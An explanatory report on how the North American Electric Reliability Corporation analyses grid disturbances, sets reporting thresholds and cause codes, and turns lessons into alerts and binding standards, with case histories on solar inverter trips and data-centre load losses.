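# NERC's event analysis, reliability assessments and lessons learned, and their use as a model for supervising AI agents

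## NERC, its regulator and the companies it oversees

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a not-for-profit body that sets technical rules for the large power plants and high-voltage lines of the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. In the United States it enforces these rules under federal supervision. It also studies disturbances, forecasts supply shortages and publishes what power companies have learned from their failures. Power systems belong to many owners, and a fault in one owner's system can harm another's customers. The industry has faced this problem since the 1960s, and anyone who tried to supervise large numbers of interacting AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users with little human direction) would face it too.

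### How a fault spreads

NERC oversees the bulk power system, which consists of interconnected large generators and high-voltage transmission lines. It does not oversee local distribution, the poles and wires that bring power down a street. This boundary affects how failures are counted. In January 2026, ice from Winter Storm Fern brought down trees and local lines, and about a million people lost power, but the operators of the bulk power system never had to cut customers off to keep it stable. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's chief executive still counted the storm as a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

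North America has three main power grids: an Eastern Interconnection, a Western Interconnection and a separate network for most of Texas, with only a few small links between them. Within each, all the generators run at a common frequency of about 60 cycles per second, whoever owns them. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traces the difficulty of running such a network to two physical facts. First, plants must produce electricity at the instant customers use it, because storing it in bulk is expensive. Batteries have eased this constraint since 2004, but only for limited periods. Second, nobody can steer the power at reasonable cost. It spreads over every available path between plant and customer, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance, which is roughly its resistance to alternating current. For parallel paths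 with impedances Z₁ to Zₙ, path *i* carries the share (1/Zᵢ) / (1/Z₁ + … + 1/Zₙ).

In a hypothetical example, three identical lines, each able to carry 400 megawatts (MW), share a load of 900 MW, so each carries 300. Lightning knocks one out, and the other two now carry 450 MW each, which is over their limit. An overloaded wire heats up, stretches and sags, and if it gets too close to a tree, current jumps across and protective equipment disconnects the line. The last line is then left with all 900 MW. The three lines may belong to three companies, and a contract to send the power over one of them doesn't affect where it flows.

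Operators guard against this with the N-1 criterion, which requires them to run the system at all times so that it would survive the loss of its most important generator or line. In the invented case, they can send no more than 800 MW, although the three lines could carry 1,200. After a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to make the system able to survive the next one, here by cutting the flow to 400 MW. Holding back capacity costs a company money, and much of the benefit goes to its neighbours.

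On 14 August 2003 the safeguards failed. FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had computer failures from 14:14. Between 15:05 and 15:57 it lost three 345-kilovolt lines, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Its lower-voltage network also began to collapse. At 16:05:57 another large line tripped, and by 16:12 much of the northeastern grid had broken into electrical islands, some with too little generation for their customers. The Task Force estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight states and Ontario. Most of these people had no dealings with FirstEnergy. The last stage, which began at 16:05:57, took about six minutes, too little time for dozens of control rooms to work out by telephone what was happening.

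Customers can also disturb the grid. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid together, cutting demand by 3.8 gigawatts. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that this was the largest event of its kind in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. When demand drops suddenly, generators produce too much power and the frequency rises. PJM responded by considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected through a disturbance.

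Grid companies therefore have an unusual reason to learn from one another. Large blackouts are rare, so a single company sees few of them, and a relay setting or piece of software that fails in one plant may be in use at many others. A company can protect its neighbours by sharing what it learns from its failures, and is at risk when they do not do the same. The Task Force's 46 recommendations included a duty to collect data for analysis after blackouts, a standing arrangement for investigating them, and a programme to spread lessons about restoring power.

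### From peer pressure to penalties

For four decades the industry tried to manage this dependence by agreement. In 1962 utilities formed an informal committee to write voluntary operating guides. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, and on the advice of the federal power regulator of the day, they founded NERC's predecessor, the National Electric Reliability Council, in 1968, with no power to punish. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), a history by two lawyers at the present regulator, describes a system that ran entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Rick Sergel, who led NERC from 2005 to 2009, reasonably argued that every owner has an interest in its neighbours' reliability, since a weak neighbour can bring down a strong one.

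Competition strained the arrangement. The old utilities had mostly owned the plants and lines in a single territory and served the customers there. In the 1990s governments began to open transmission lines to rival sellers and to separate the operation of plants from that of lines, so a company that left capacity idle for everyone's benefit might now be helping a competitor. In 1997 a panel convened by the Council proposed replacing the Council with an organisation that could set standards, measure compliance and enforce them. The panel wanted independent governors and government oversight, but it also wanted the industry to keep regulating itself, because the industry had the technical knowledge. The design was based on American securities markets, where bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange discipline their own members and a federal commission oversees them.

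NERC's board approved a draft law along these lines in February 1999. Several bills in Congress included it, but none passed. The disputes were mostly about regional arrangements and the balance between state and federal power.

The 2003 blackout ended the delay. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the collapse. The Task Force's top recommendation was mandatory standards, with penalties. In August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. According to First and Faugust, section 215 copied NERC's draft almost word for word.

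The blackout showed that peer pressure had not made companies comply when it mattered. It is harder to say whether fines would have prevented the blackout. OGJ's *Task force* (2004), a trade-press summary of the findings, lists the causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a shortage of reactive power (the part of the supply that holds voltage up). The threat of a fine can plausibly get a company to maintain its lines, but it is less clear how it helps an operator whose computers have just failed. The Task Force asked for better training and better tools as well as penalties.

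The new regime took two years to set up. In July 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC as the country's Electric Reliability Organization, the single body that section 215 provides for. FERC approved a first set of 83 mandatory standards in March 2007, and they took effect on 4 June. Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* records that violations could lead to sanctions from 18 June. ElectricNet's *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007) gives the maximum fine as $1 million a day.

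### Who does what

FERC, an independent federal agency, oversees NERC. NERC drafts the standards in a process open to the industry, and FERC approves them or sends them back. Under the law (govinfo's *Title 16—Conservation*), FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not to its views on competition. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a subject the industry has neglected.

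In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to propose rules for data centres and other large computing loads by the end of the year, as Henry and Quigley (2026) told a working group of the Texas grid operator in *Texas RE Update*. The first ballot on the drafts closed in September. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the rules would cover computing loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). That is fast for NERC's standards process, and it took FERC's order to achieve it.

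NERC is not a government agency, as Congress specified in law. It delegates much of its daily work to six Regional Entities, which FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region* lists as the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), ReliabilityFirst, SERC and the Texas Reliability Entity. They audit companies, conduct spot checks and investigate disturbances in their areas, while NERC supervises them and FERC supervises NERC.

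The registered entities are at the bottom. They are the companies and public bodies that own, operate or use the bulk power system and must obey the standards. Federal regulations require them to register, which they do by function. Henry and Quigley list fourteen functions. A generator owner, for example, maintains a power plant, while a transmission operator runs the local high-voltage network. A reliability coordinator monitors a wide region and directs emergency operations there. One company may hold several functions, each with its own duties.

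The register has lagged behind changes in technology. Many solar, wind and battery plants were once too small to have to register, although together they can disturb a whole region. WECC told their owners that standards would apply from 15 May 2026 to plants of 20 megavolt-amperes (a measure of capacity) or more that connect at 60 kilovolts or above. In August 2026 the register still had no category for data centres, so a data centre had to register only if it met one of the existing definitions, for example by owning a large enough generator.

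When a company breaks a standard, the Regional Entity assesses how much risk the violation created. After notice and the chance of a hearing, NERC may impose a penalty and must file the record with FERC. The penalty cannot take effect before the 31st day after that filing, and FERC may confirm it, change it or set it aside. FERC can also skip these steps and bring its own case.

### Punishing and studying under one roof

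Section 215 also requires NERC to periodically assess the reliability and adequacy of the bulk power system in North America. Adequacy means having enough supply to meet demand. For these assessments, NERC relies largely on information from power companies, which it can also fine.

The two powers differ in scope. Congress barred both NERC and FERC from ordering anyone to build a power plant or transmission line, and from enforcing adequacy standards, so NERC can only advise when it forecasts a shortage. In November 2026, it warned that limits on transmission lines and gas pipelines could leave parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England short of power in extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). NERC can publish such a warning and repeat it to Congress, but it depends on others to build the new lines and power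 plants.

Disturbances are different because the same failure can concern both sides of the organisation. If a line trips because its owner set a relay wrongly, other owners need to know, and the wrong setting may also violate a standard. Section 215 does not protect a company that reports its own failure. Its closest provision requires any penalty to take account of the company's efforts to correct the violation promptly.

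Combining these roles makes sense because engineers who study failures know which rules are missing, and a body with legal powers can demand data. The drawback is that a candid account of a mistake may become evidence against whoever wrote it.

NERC has separate procedures for enforcement and analysis, but the same organisations do both. Its rules cover compliance enforcement in Section 400 and reliability assessment and performance analysis in Section 800. Its agreements with the Regional Entities make a similar distinction, though they assign both tasks to the same regional body. FERC's *Order Conditionally Approving Revised Pro Forma Delegation Agreement* (2010) describes the authority to audit and investigate companies as one delegation and lists event analysis and reliability assessments among other services that support NERC's work.

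A company may thus deal with the same institutions through five instruments, each with its own purpose:

- Mandatory notification: soon after a disturbance of a listed kind, the company tells the authorities that it has happened.
- Event analysis: the company, its Regional Entity and NERC work out what happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence, without ruling on violations.
- Forward assessment: NERC forecasts whether supply will meet demand in the coming season or decade.
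- Backward performance report: NERC measures how reliably the bulk power system ran in the past year and in the years before it.
- Compliance investigation: a Regional Entity, NERC or FERC establishes whether the company violated a binding standard, and a penalty may follow.

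## What counts as a grid event and how it is analysed

Equipment on a large grid breaks often, and most breakdowns concern only the company that owns the equipment. NERC sets thresholds to identify disturbances that other companies could learn from. NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) contains these thresholds. Version 4.0 of the process took effect on 1 January 2020, and NERC's staff were still using its categories in 2025, when they advised on a new reporting rule.

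A disturbance counts as an event if it meets one of the thresholds. Taking part in event analysis is voluntary, but the legal duties around the process make it less optional in practice.

### The five categories

Events fall into five categories according to their effect on the grid. These are the main thresholds:

| Category | Generation or load lost | Size of any part of the grid that breaks away | Other triggers |
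|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW or more of inverter-based resources; 500–1,999 MW when a whole plant of three or more generators trips; 1,400–1,999 MW of generation in Texas | 100–999 MW | Three or more facilities trip contrary to design; a control centre loses monitoring or control for 30 minutes |
| 2 | 300 MW or more of firm load for over 15 minutes | 1,000–4,999 MW | A nuclear plant loses all off-site power |
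| 3 | 2,000 MW or more of generation or load | 5,000–10,000 MW | Florida separates from the Eastern Interconnection without losing load |
| 4 | 5,001–9,999 MW of generation or load | More than 10,000 MW | None |
| 5 | 10,000 MW or more of generation or load | None | None |

An inverter-based resource is a solar, wind or battery plant connected through power electronics. Software controls how the plant responds to a disturbance. Firm load is demand that a supplier has committed to serve without interruption. If an event meets several thresholds, the highest category applies. Storms also count as events, although NERC tells companies to restore power before analysing them.

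The blackout of August 2003 was more than six times the size that category 5 requires. Under today's criteria, FirstEnergy could also have had a category 1 event earlier that afternoon, about 20 minutes before it lost its first large line. A control centre now has a category 1 event once it has lost monitoring or control for 30 minutes, badly enough to impair its operators' decisions. FirstEnergy's computers began to fail 51 minutes before the line did.

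Categories measure an event's consequences, so they are a rough guide to how much analysts can learn from it. NERC allows analysts to study an event in more or less depth than its category suggests, depending on how valuable they expect the lessons to be.

### From first notice to closure

The process has six steps:

1. The registered entity assesses the disturbance, proposes a category and notifies its Regional Entity.
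2. The company and the Regional Entity hold a planning meeting or call, if the Regional Entity or NERC thinks they need one. They confirm the category, divide up the work, set dates and decide whether any data needs protection.
3. The company writes a brief report and sends it to the Regional Entity, which reviews it and passes it to NERC.
4. For events in category 3 or above, a full Event Analysis Report follows. It covers the sequence of events, the factors that caused them and the corrective actions.
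5. The company drafts lessons for the rest of the industry, if the event has produced any.
6. NERC and the Regional Entity review the reports and close the event.

Every event that meets a threshold calls for a brief report. Smaller events may also lead to a full report if someone asks for one. The affected company, a group of affected companies or a joint team chosen at the planning meeting can write the full report. When an event crosses regional borders, NERC and the Regional Entities choose one region to lead. NERC's chief executive can take over any analysis at the national level. If a government authority opens a formal review with NERC, the two agree on the team's members.

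In most cases, the company writes the account of its own failure. Its engineers know the equipment and hold the records, so an outsider would have to rely on them anyway. But the company has a reputation to protect, and review by the Regional Entity and NERC is the main check on what it leaves out.

An analysis also needs data, which can be lost quickly because recorders at power plants have limited memory and write over old measurements. NERC expects companies to capture the relevant data after any event. For events in category 3 or above, the Regional Entity sends a formal data retention hold, an instruction to preserve records, if it or NERC considers one necessary. NERC makes no provision for a formal notice below category 3, but the planning meeting may still discuss whether a hold is needed. Companies can decline to join an analysis, but federal regulations still oblige owners, operators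 and users of the bulk power system to hand over data on request.

### The notice a company must give

Notification comes before any of this analysis and is mandatory under reliability standard EOP-004. The version FERC quotes, EOP-004-4, requires each company it covers to have a plan for reporting listed types of event to NERC and to others, such as its reliability coordinator or the police. ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting* gives the deadline as 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later. This period starts when the company recognises that the disturbance has met a threshold, which may be some time after the disturbance itself.

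The Department of Energy has its own reporting requirement, which companies meet with form OE-417. In April 2025, a NERC event-analysis specialist told the team drafting a new version of EOP-004 that most companies send NERC this form instead of NERC's own. NERC receives a copy only if the sender ticks a box marked "Notify NERC", according to NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2023-01 EOP-004 IBR Event Reporting DT Meeting* (2025).

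EOP-004 requires companies to send a short notice quickly to alert others, without having to explain the event. Event analysis is a slower, more detailed search for causes, and it is voluntary. The two schemes have overlapping but different thresholds, so a disturbance can qualify for one and not the other. In practice, a notice often leads to an analysis. When a company in ReliabilityFirst's region submits a notice, a member of the regional staff contacts the company and encourages it to take part in event analysis.

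When a company doesn't report an event, analysts can therefore lose the evidence they need. NERC monitors the grid's frequency and can tell from a sudden dip that a large amount of generation has gone offline, but it then has to find out which company's. The specialist told the drafting team that by the time NERC reaches the right company, new measurements have often replaced the ones it needs. When the company reports the event itself, NERC can reach the plant in time to get them.

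### Closing the gap for solar, wind and batteries

Under EOP-004-4, a loss of generation triggers a mandatory notice at 2,000 MW in the Eastern, Western and Quebec interconnections and at 1,400 MW in Texas, according to NERC's *Project 2023-01 Webinar* (2024). Those thresholds suit large conventional power stations, but inverter-based resources such as solar plants tend to fail differently. A brief disturbance on a transmission line can cause the software at many solar plants to cut their output at once, and the combined loss may be large without reaching 2,000 MW. Several widespread solar losses fell short of the mandatory threshold.

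After one such disturbance, a November 2020 NERC report recommended changes. Category 1i of the voluntary process already covered these losses when they reached 500 MW. But NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) describes reliance on that process as ad hoc and notes that its timelines are much longer. In May 2023, NERC began work on EOP-004-5, which would require companies to report such losses promptly.

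The drafters first proposed to use the same 500 MW threshold for every grid. NERC's *EOP-004-5 Technical Rationale* (2023) argued that the new duty would not create too much paperwork, because companies had reported about 11 events of this kind between January 2020 and June 2023, or roughly three a year across North America. The first draft won only 32% approval from the industry in 2023.

The team then moved to a different threshold for each grid, because a loss that matters in a small grid may matter little in a large one. It took the figures from a NERC definition that grid operators already used. NERC's event-analysis specialist accepted that 500 MW was low for a system as big as the Eastern Interconnection. The second ballot ended in January 2026 with 91% approval.

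The thresholds that the team chose in 2025 compare with the others as follows, in megawatts:

| Grid | Mandatory notice, any generation (EOP-004-4) | Mandatory notice, inverter-based resources (2025 draft of EOP-004-5) | Voluntary event analysis, inverter-based resources (category 1i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 2,000 | 900 | 500 |
| Western | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Texas | 1,400 | 800 | 500 |
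| Quebec | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |

The new standard also makes the balancing authority, the body that keeps supply equal to demand in an area, responsible for adding up losses across plants. If twelve solar plants with different owners each lose 50 MW, the grid loses 600 MW, but no owner sees anything remarkable. The balancing authority compares the plants' combined output before and after the disturbance, using measurements they already send it, and looks for losses within 30 seconds. The short window helps distinguish failures from passing clouds. The drafters intended from the start to exclude losses caused by changes in wind or sunlight, as well as deliberate cuts in output.

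NERC's board adopted the standard on 17 June 2026, and NERC submitted it to FERC on 10 July, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), a notice from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. In *Standards Update*, Coyne (2026) told companies in Texas that FERC had approved it on 10 August. The duty did not take effect immediately, and Coyne's list of coming enforcement dates, drawn up later that month, did not include it. NERC's *Project 2023-01 EOP-004 IBR Event Reporting DT Meeting Notes* (2025) show that in May 2025 the drafting team still favoured a two-year implementation period because some balancing authorities would need time to set up monitoring. If the final plan kept that period, the duty will not begin before August 2028, nearly eight years after NERC's recommendation.

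The Department of Energy also has to change its form OE-417 to match, so that companies can keep reporting on one form. NERC asked it to do so in April 2026, and the department expected to begin the necessary rulemaking that summer.

### Three hard cases

A loss of 600 MW of solar power belongs in category 1i if the plants' control systems cut output in response to a voltage or frequency disturbance elsewhere. It then calls for a brief report, and a full one only if someone requests it. Category 1i does not apply if the cause was a fault in the plants' own inverters or in the equipment that connects them to the grid, although another trigger might. EOP-004-4 requires no notice of a 600 MW loss in any of the four grids. Under the 2025 draft thresholds, EOP-004-5 would require notice in the Western and Quebec grids but not in the Eastern grid or Texas.

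In the disturbance near Odessa, Texas, on 4 June 2022, solar plants and conventional generators together lost 2,555 MW. NERC's *Quick Reference Guide* puts the event in category 3a, which starts at 2,000 MW. The category depends on the total loss, regardless of how much came from each type of generator. The loss also exceeded the 1,400 MW threshold for a mandatory notice in Texas. Category 3 events lead to a full report and possibly a formal data hold.

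Large electricity users are the most awkward case. Many data centres have equipment that switches them from the grid to their own backup supply when the voltage dips, so that the computers keep running. NERC's load thresholds refer to an "unintended" loss, and the owner could argue that this loss was intended because the equipment did what it was installed to do.

That argument is weak, because other parts of the categories include actions that follow a design. Category 1 includes some deliberate separations of New Brunswick or Florida by protective schemes that worked properly. An inverter that trips according to its settings also counts. NERC's board took a similar view of computing loads in April 2026, when it referred to their "unexpected disconnection" and noted that planning studies had not predicted the losses. On this reading, the 3.8 gigawatts that left the grid in Northern Virginia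 in July 2026 would fall in category 3.

Smaller losses of this kind can fall outside the categories. Suppose that data centres drawing 1,500 MW disconnect together and reconnect after ten minutes. The loss is too small for category 3 and too short for category 2, whose 300 MW threshold applies only after 15 minutes. A 1,500 MW loss of solar power would be three times the threshold for category 1i, but that category covers generation and has no counterpart for load.

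The 2019 categories predate most of the problem with large loads. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) reports that many large electronic loads arrived in Texas in 2022 or later. By May 2025 the large loads that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, had approved to draw power had reached a combined peak of 3,352 MW, and data centres and cryptocurrency miners made up more than 90% of the approved capacity. A disturbance that disconnected all of these loads at that peak would have passed the category 3 threshold. NERC has analysed many losses of large loads since 2022 despite the gap in the categories, but a company can still have a sizeable loss that no category prompts it to report.

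### What size leaves out

NERC's specialist told the drafting team that event analysis exists mainly to find common ways of failing and correct them before they do serious harm. Thresholds based on size serve that purpose poorly. For example, a faulty software setting may trip a single 100 MW plant on a quiet day and go unnoticed. If fifty other plants use the same setting, a large event may follow, and analysts could have learned the same lesson from the small one with less harm.

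Near misses are even harder to catch, but some of NERC's triggers cover them. If a control centre loses its monitoring for half an hour, that counts as an event even if it causes no outage. So does a line carrying more than its safe limit for too long, even if the line survives. These triggers work because NERC knew in advance which conditions were dangerous, so they can't catch a danger that nobody has listed.

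NERC acknowledges that its five categories do not cover every event, and it encourages companies to report other significant ones, which it files as unqualified, or category 0. A company can submit the ordinary brief report, or it can skip the analysis and send its Regional Entity a lesson, for example about an equipment defect that other owners may share.

Category 0 takes little effort and can capture unexpected events, but it depends on a company noticing that a harmless occurrence mattered and then choosing to write about it. The record for category 1i suggests that voluntary reporting can produce few reports even when the threshold is clear. From March 2020 to April 2025, NERC received 16 category 1i reports, about three a year. They came from just three organisations, all balancing authorities, and none concerned the Eastern Interconnection.

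This pattern may have innocent explanations. Balancing authorities are the ones who can see a loss spread over many plants, and a large grid may ride through disturbances that would disrupt a small one. But because reporting is voluntary, a low count could mean either that a region had few events or that few people reported them.

The team drafting EOP-004-5 faced this problem with category 1j, which covers the sudden loss of a direct-current link between two grids. The team had considered making these losses reportable too. NERC's staff had never received a report in the category, and the team dropped the idea in August 2025, as recorded in NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2023-01 EOP-004 IBR Event Reporting Drafting Team Meeting* (2025). The team had other reasons, and such losses may well be rare, but the absence of voluntary reports is weak evidence that a mandatory rule would produce none.

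### From causes to codes

Once the analysts know the order in which things happened, they look for the root cause. They ask why each failure occurred, and then why that cause was present, until they reach something they could correct to prevent a recurrence. For the more significant events, the company, its Regional Entity and NERC do this together, as MRO's *Event Analysis* describes for the Midwest. They then assign cause codes, which are standard labels for comparing the event with others.

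The first two characters of each code give a broad family of causes: A1 for design and engineering, A2 for equipment and material, A3 for individual human performance, A4 for management and organisation, A5 for communication and A6 for training. Further characters narrow the cause. The distinction between A3 and A4 matters most for the remedy. A3 covers what a person did or failed to do, while A4 covers features of the company that made the mistake likely or let it pass, such as a missing check, a poor procedure or too few staff.

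Suppose lightning strikes a transmission line and its relays correctly disconnect it. Three other lines at the same substation then trip, though nothing is wrong with them. Three facilities have gone out contrary to design, so this is a category 1 event and the company writes a brief report.

The relays on the healthy lines were working, which rules out A2. They tripped because of their settings. The company's engineers had calculated the right settings, so A1 does not apply either, but a month earlier a technician had loaded an old settings file by mistake. This is an individual error, which is coded A3.

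If the analysts stopped there, the company would retrain the technician, and the next technician could make the same mistake. If they go on, they find that the company had no rule for withdrawing old files and didn't require a second person to check a relay after work on it. These organisational causes, coded A4, are better candidates for the root cause, and the A3 code remains as a contributing cause. If the engineers had also failed to tell the field crew about the new settings, the analysts would add an A5 code.

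Outside the company, a coded event is useful mainly for comparison with others. A subcommittee of industry experts looks for trends across events, and NERC may respond with an alert to the industry or a change to its standards. In June 2024 Ed Ruck of NERC's staff was due to present an analysis of the event data on human and organisational performance to a technical committee, according to the agenda in NERC's *Reliability and Security Technical Committee Meeting* (2024).

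The trends are reliable only if the inquiries behind them are thorough. If forty companies each attribute an event to a technician's mistake and look no further, the data will show forty careless technicians but not the check that all the companies lacked. Organisational causes take longer to find, and they reflect badly on the managers who approve the company's report. A low count of A4 codes could therefore mean either that companies are well run or that their analysts stopped early.

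## From one disturbance to lessons, alerts and binding standards

An event report helps the company that wrote it. To help other companies, NERC has to put the findings into a form they will see and have some reason to act on. It can publish a lesson, write a voluntary guideline, send out an alert or propose a binding standard. Companies may ignore a lesson, whereas they can be fined for violating a standard, but a standard takes years to write. NERC has worked through these options twice in the past decade, once for solar plants that stop producing power when a nearby line fails and once for data centres that stop drawing power when that happens.

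### How a company's problem becomes a lesson

A lesson learned is a short published account of a problem and its correction, normally without the company's name. Under NERC's Event Analysis Process, the company that had the problem usually writes the draft. The draft explains what went wrong, what the company did about it and what other companies should check in their own systems. It omits confidential material, such as details that would help someone attack a substation. The Regional Entity, NERC's staff and technical experts from the industry review the draft, and NERC then posts it on its website.

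Lessons have no legal force. NRECA's *North American Electricity Reliability Organization Inverter-Based Resources & Distributed Energy Resources* (2024), an advisory for rural electric cooperatives, quotes NERC's standard disclaimer that lessons do not create requirements or change existing ones. A company can read a lesson and do nothing without breaking a rule, and without anyone finding out.

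NERC published more than two lessons a month from the start of the programme, 45 in all between April 2010 and November 2011. In February 2011 a cold snap disabled power plants in Texas and the Southwest. Companies made 55 submissions about it, which NERC merged into 22 lessons. Merging saves readers from repetition and makes it harder to guess which company had which problem. It can also hide how common a problem was, because a lesson drawn from six companies may look much like a lesson drawn from one.

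In January 2025 NERC published an incident review of a disturbance in which about 1,500 MW of demand disconnected from the Eastern Interconnection almost at once. The review is longer than most lessons, but it has the same purpose and doesn't name the companies. A 230-kilovolt line developed a fault, and automatic equipment kept trying to switch the line back on, so customers nearby experienced six voltage dips in quick succession. Many of those customers were data centres whose control systems counted the dips. After three within a minute, the systems moved the computers to backup power and left them there until someone reconnected them by hand.

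The grid's own protection had worked properly. POWER Magazine's *Ride-Through*, a commentary on the case, points out that protection on the customers' side shed all of the load. Grid companies therefore needed to find out how their largest customers had set their equipment, which many had never asked.

### Three levels of alert

An alert goes directly to the registered entities that NERC thinks should act on it. It has one of three levels:

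| Level | Name | What it obliges a company to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry Advisory | Nothing. NERC is passing on information. |
| 2 | Industry Recommendation | Acknowledge the alert and report to NERC on the actions it recommends. |
| 3 | Essential Action | Acknowledge and report as for Level 2, on actions that NERC considers essential for reliability. NERC's board must approve the alert first. |

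At the upper two alert levels, a company must respond but need not do what NERC advises. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's note on the Level 3 alert of May 2026, explains that companies face no penalty for leaving Essential Actions undone. Companies had a week to acknowledge that alert and until 3 August to answer 33 questions about it.

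Requiring an answer still has some value. A company that has to describe its procedures to NERC may discover that it has none, and NERC learns how widespread a weakness is. But if every notice demands a reply, staff will start to treat replies as paperwork. Morgan Lewis (2011) reported that most panelists at a FERC conference that year praised the alerts, and some warned against overusing them. NERC has rarely used the top level, and the alert of May 2026 was only the third, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The other two dealt with cold weather in 2023 and inverter-based resources in 2025.

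### Solar plants: nine years to a binding rule

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire spread to a corridor of high-voltage lines in southern California and caused 15 faults in a day. Four of them led to large losses of solar power, the worst at 11:45, when plants cut their output by nearly 1,200 MW. The plants stopped producing because of how their inverters reacted to the disturbance. The faults had not cut them off from the grid, as NERC notes in its guide to this work.

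Some inverters misread the distorted voltage as a sudden change in frequency and shut down. Others went into momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops feeding current into the grid until the voltage recovers. Both reactions depended largely on settings in the inverters' software.

NERC published its analysis in June 2017, ten months after the fire, and issued a Level 2 alert the same month. On 9 October 2017 another fire caused two faults near Los Angeles, and solar output fell by about 900 MW, but NERC found no repeat of the false frequency readings. Companies had fixed that problem after NERC's warning, but the same machines had others. Most of the inverters that shut down this time had reacted to voltage spikes lasting less than one cycle of the alternating current, and a significant number went into momentary cessation.

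NERC issued a second Level 2 alert in May 2018, recommending ways to keep inverters running through faults and to restore their current quickly. It published a guideline on plant performance that September and another on connection requirements a year later. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines in 2019. By then a solar developer could learn from public documents how its inverters should behave, but no binding standard required a plant to keep producing through a fault.

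Large losses continued:

| Date | Place | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2016 | Southern California (Blue Cut fire) | Nearly 1,200 MW |
| 9 October 2017 | Southern California (Canyon 2 fire) | About 900 MW |
| 7 July 2020 | Southern California (San Fernando) | About 1,000 MW |
| 9 May 2021 | Odessa, Texas | More than 1,100 MW |
| 4 June 2022 | Odessa, Texas | 2,555 MW, including conventional plants |
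| April 2023 | Southwest Utah | 921 MW |

NERC also analysed two disturbances in California in 2018, four more there in the summer of 2021, and the first major disturbances to involve batteries, which happened in 2022.

The Odessa disturbances are the most troubling because they happened in the same area 13 months apart. In May 2021 an ordinary fault, which the line's protection cleared correctly, affected solar plants up to 200 miles away. NERC and the Texas Reliability Entity published their analysis that September. Nine months later it happened again with a larger loss, about 1,700 MW of it from solar plants. In March 2023 NERC sent a third Level 2 alert, which described the problems at the Texas plants as systemic. The following month nine solar plants in Utah failed to ride through another ordinary fault.

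Part of the problem was that NERC could not reach everyone who needed to act. Its alerts went to owners of larger solar plants, because owners had to register only if a plant exceeded 75 megavolt-amperes and connected at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC encouraged owners of smaller plants to follow the same advice but could not require them to reply.

On 19 October 2023, FERC stopped relying on voluntary action and issued Order 901, which directed NERC to write mandatory standards on data sharing, computer models, planning studies and the performance of inverter-based resources. FERC cited 12 NERC reports on how these plants behave in disturbances and remarked that the industry had known of the problem since at least 2016.

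Three of the resulting standards deal most directly with what went wrong in California and Texas. PRC-028 requires plants to have equipment that records disturbances. PRC-029 requires them to ride through disturbances. PRC-030 requires owners to investigate unexpected changes in a plant's output and correct the causes.

The draft of PRC-029 failed its third industry ballot in 2024. NERC then used a special procedure that lets its board step in when the industry votes down a standard that FERC has ordered. It held a technical conference in September and, after industry objections, dropped the idea of limits stricter than those in IEEE 2800, a voluntary engineering standard from 2022. It submitted PRC-029 to FERC on 4 November 2024, FERC's deadline. FERC approved PRC-028 and PRC-030 in February 2025 and PRC-029 on 24 July 2025, almost nine years after the Blue Cut fire.

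FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) now requires a plant to stay connected and keep operating for a minimum time in each range of voltage and frequency. The plant may disconnect if the voltage goes outside its limits more than four times in ten seconds. The data centres that left the grid did so after three dips in a minute, well below that threshold.

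Many existing plants will never meet the whole standard. If a plant was already running when the rule took effect and its hardware cannot comply, the owner may apply for an exemption that lasts until it replaces the hardware. FERC accepted this to avoid forcing plants into early retirement, but told NERC to report later on how the exemptions affect reliability. It also asked for clearer rules on the evidence an owner must produce. The revised standard, PRC-029-2, passed its ballot in July 2026 with 88% approval, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary* (2026).

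FERC approved another group of standards under Order 901, on models and data, in February 2026. That August, ten years after the fire, Texas RE listed the order's standards on planning and operational studies as unfinished.

### Data centres: a faster start

The disturbance in NERC's 2025 incident review happened on 10 July 2024 in Dominion Energy's territory in Northern Virginia. PJM confirms that the loss was about 1,500 MW. It was spread across 60 points and 25 substations, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), so no single failure at a customer's site could explain it.

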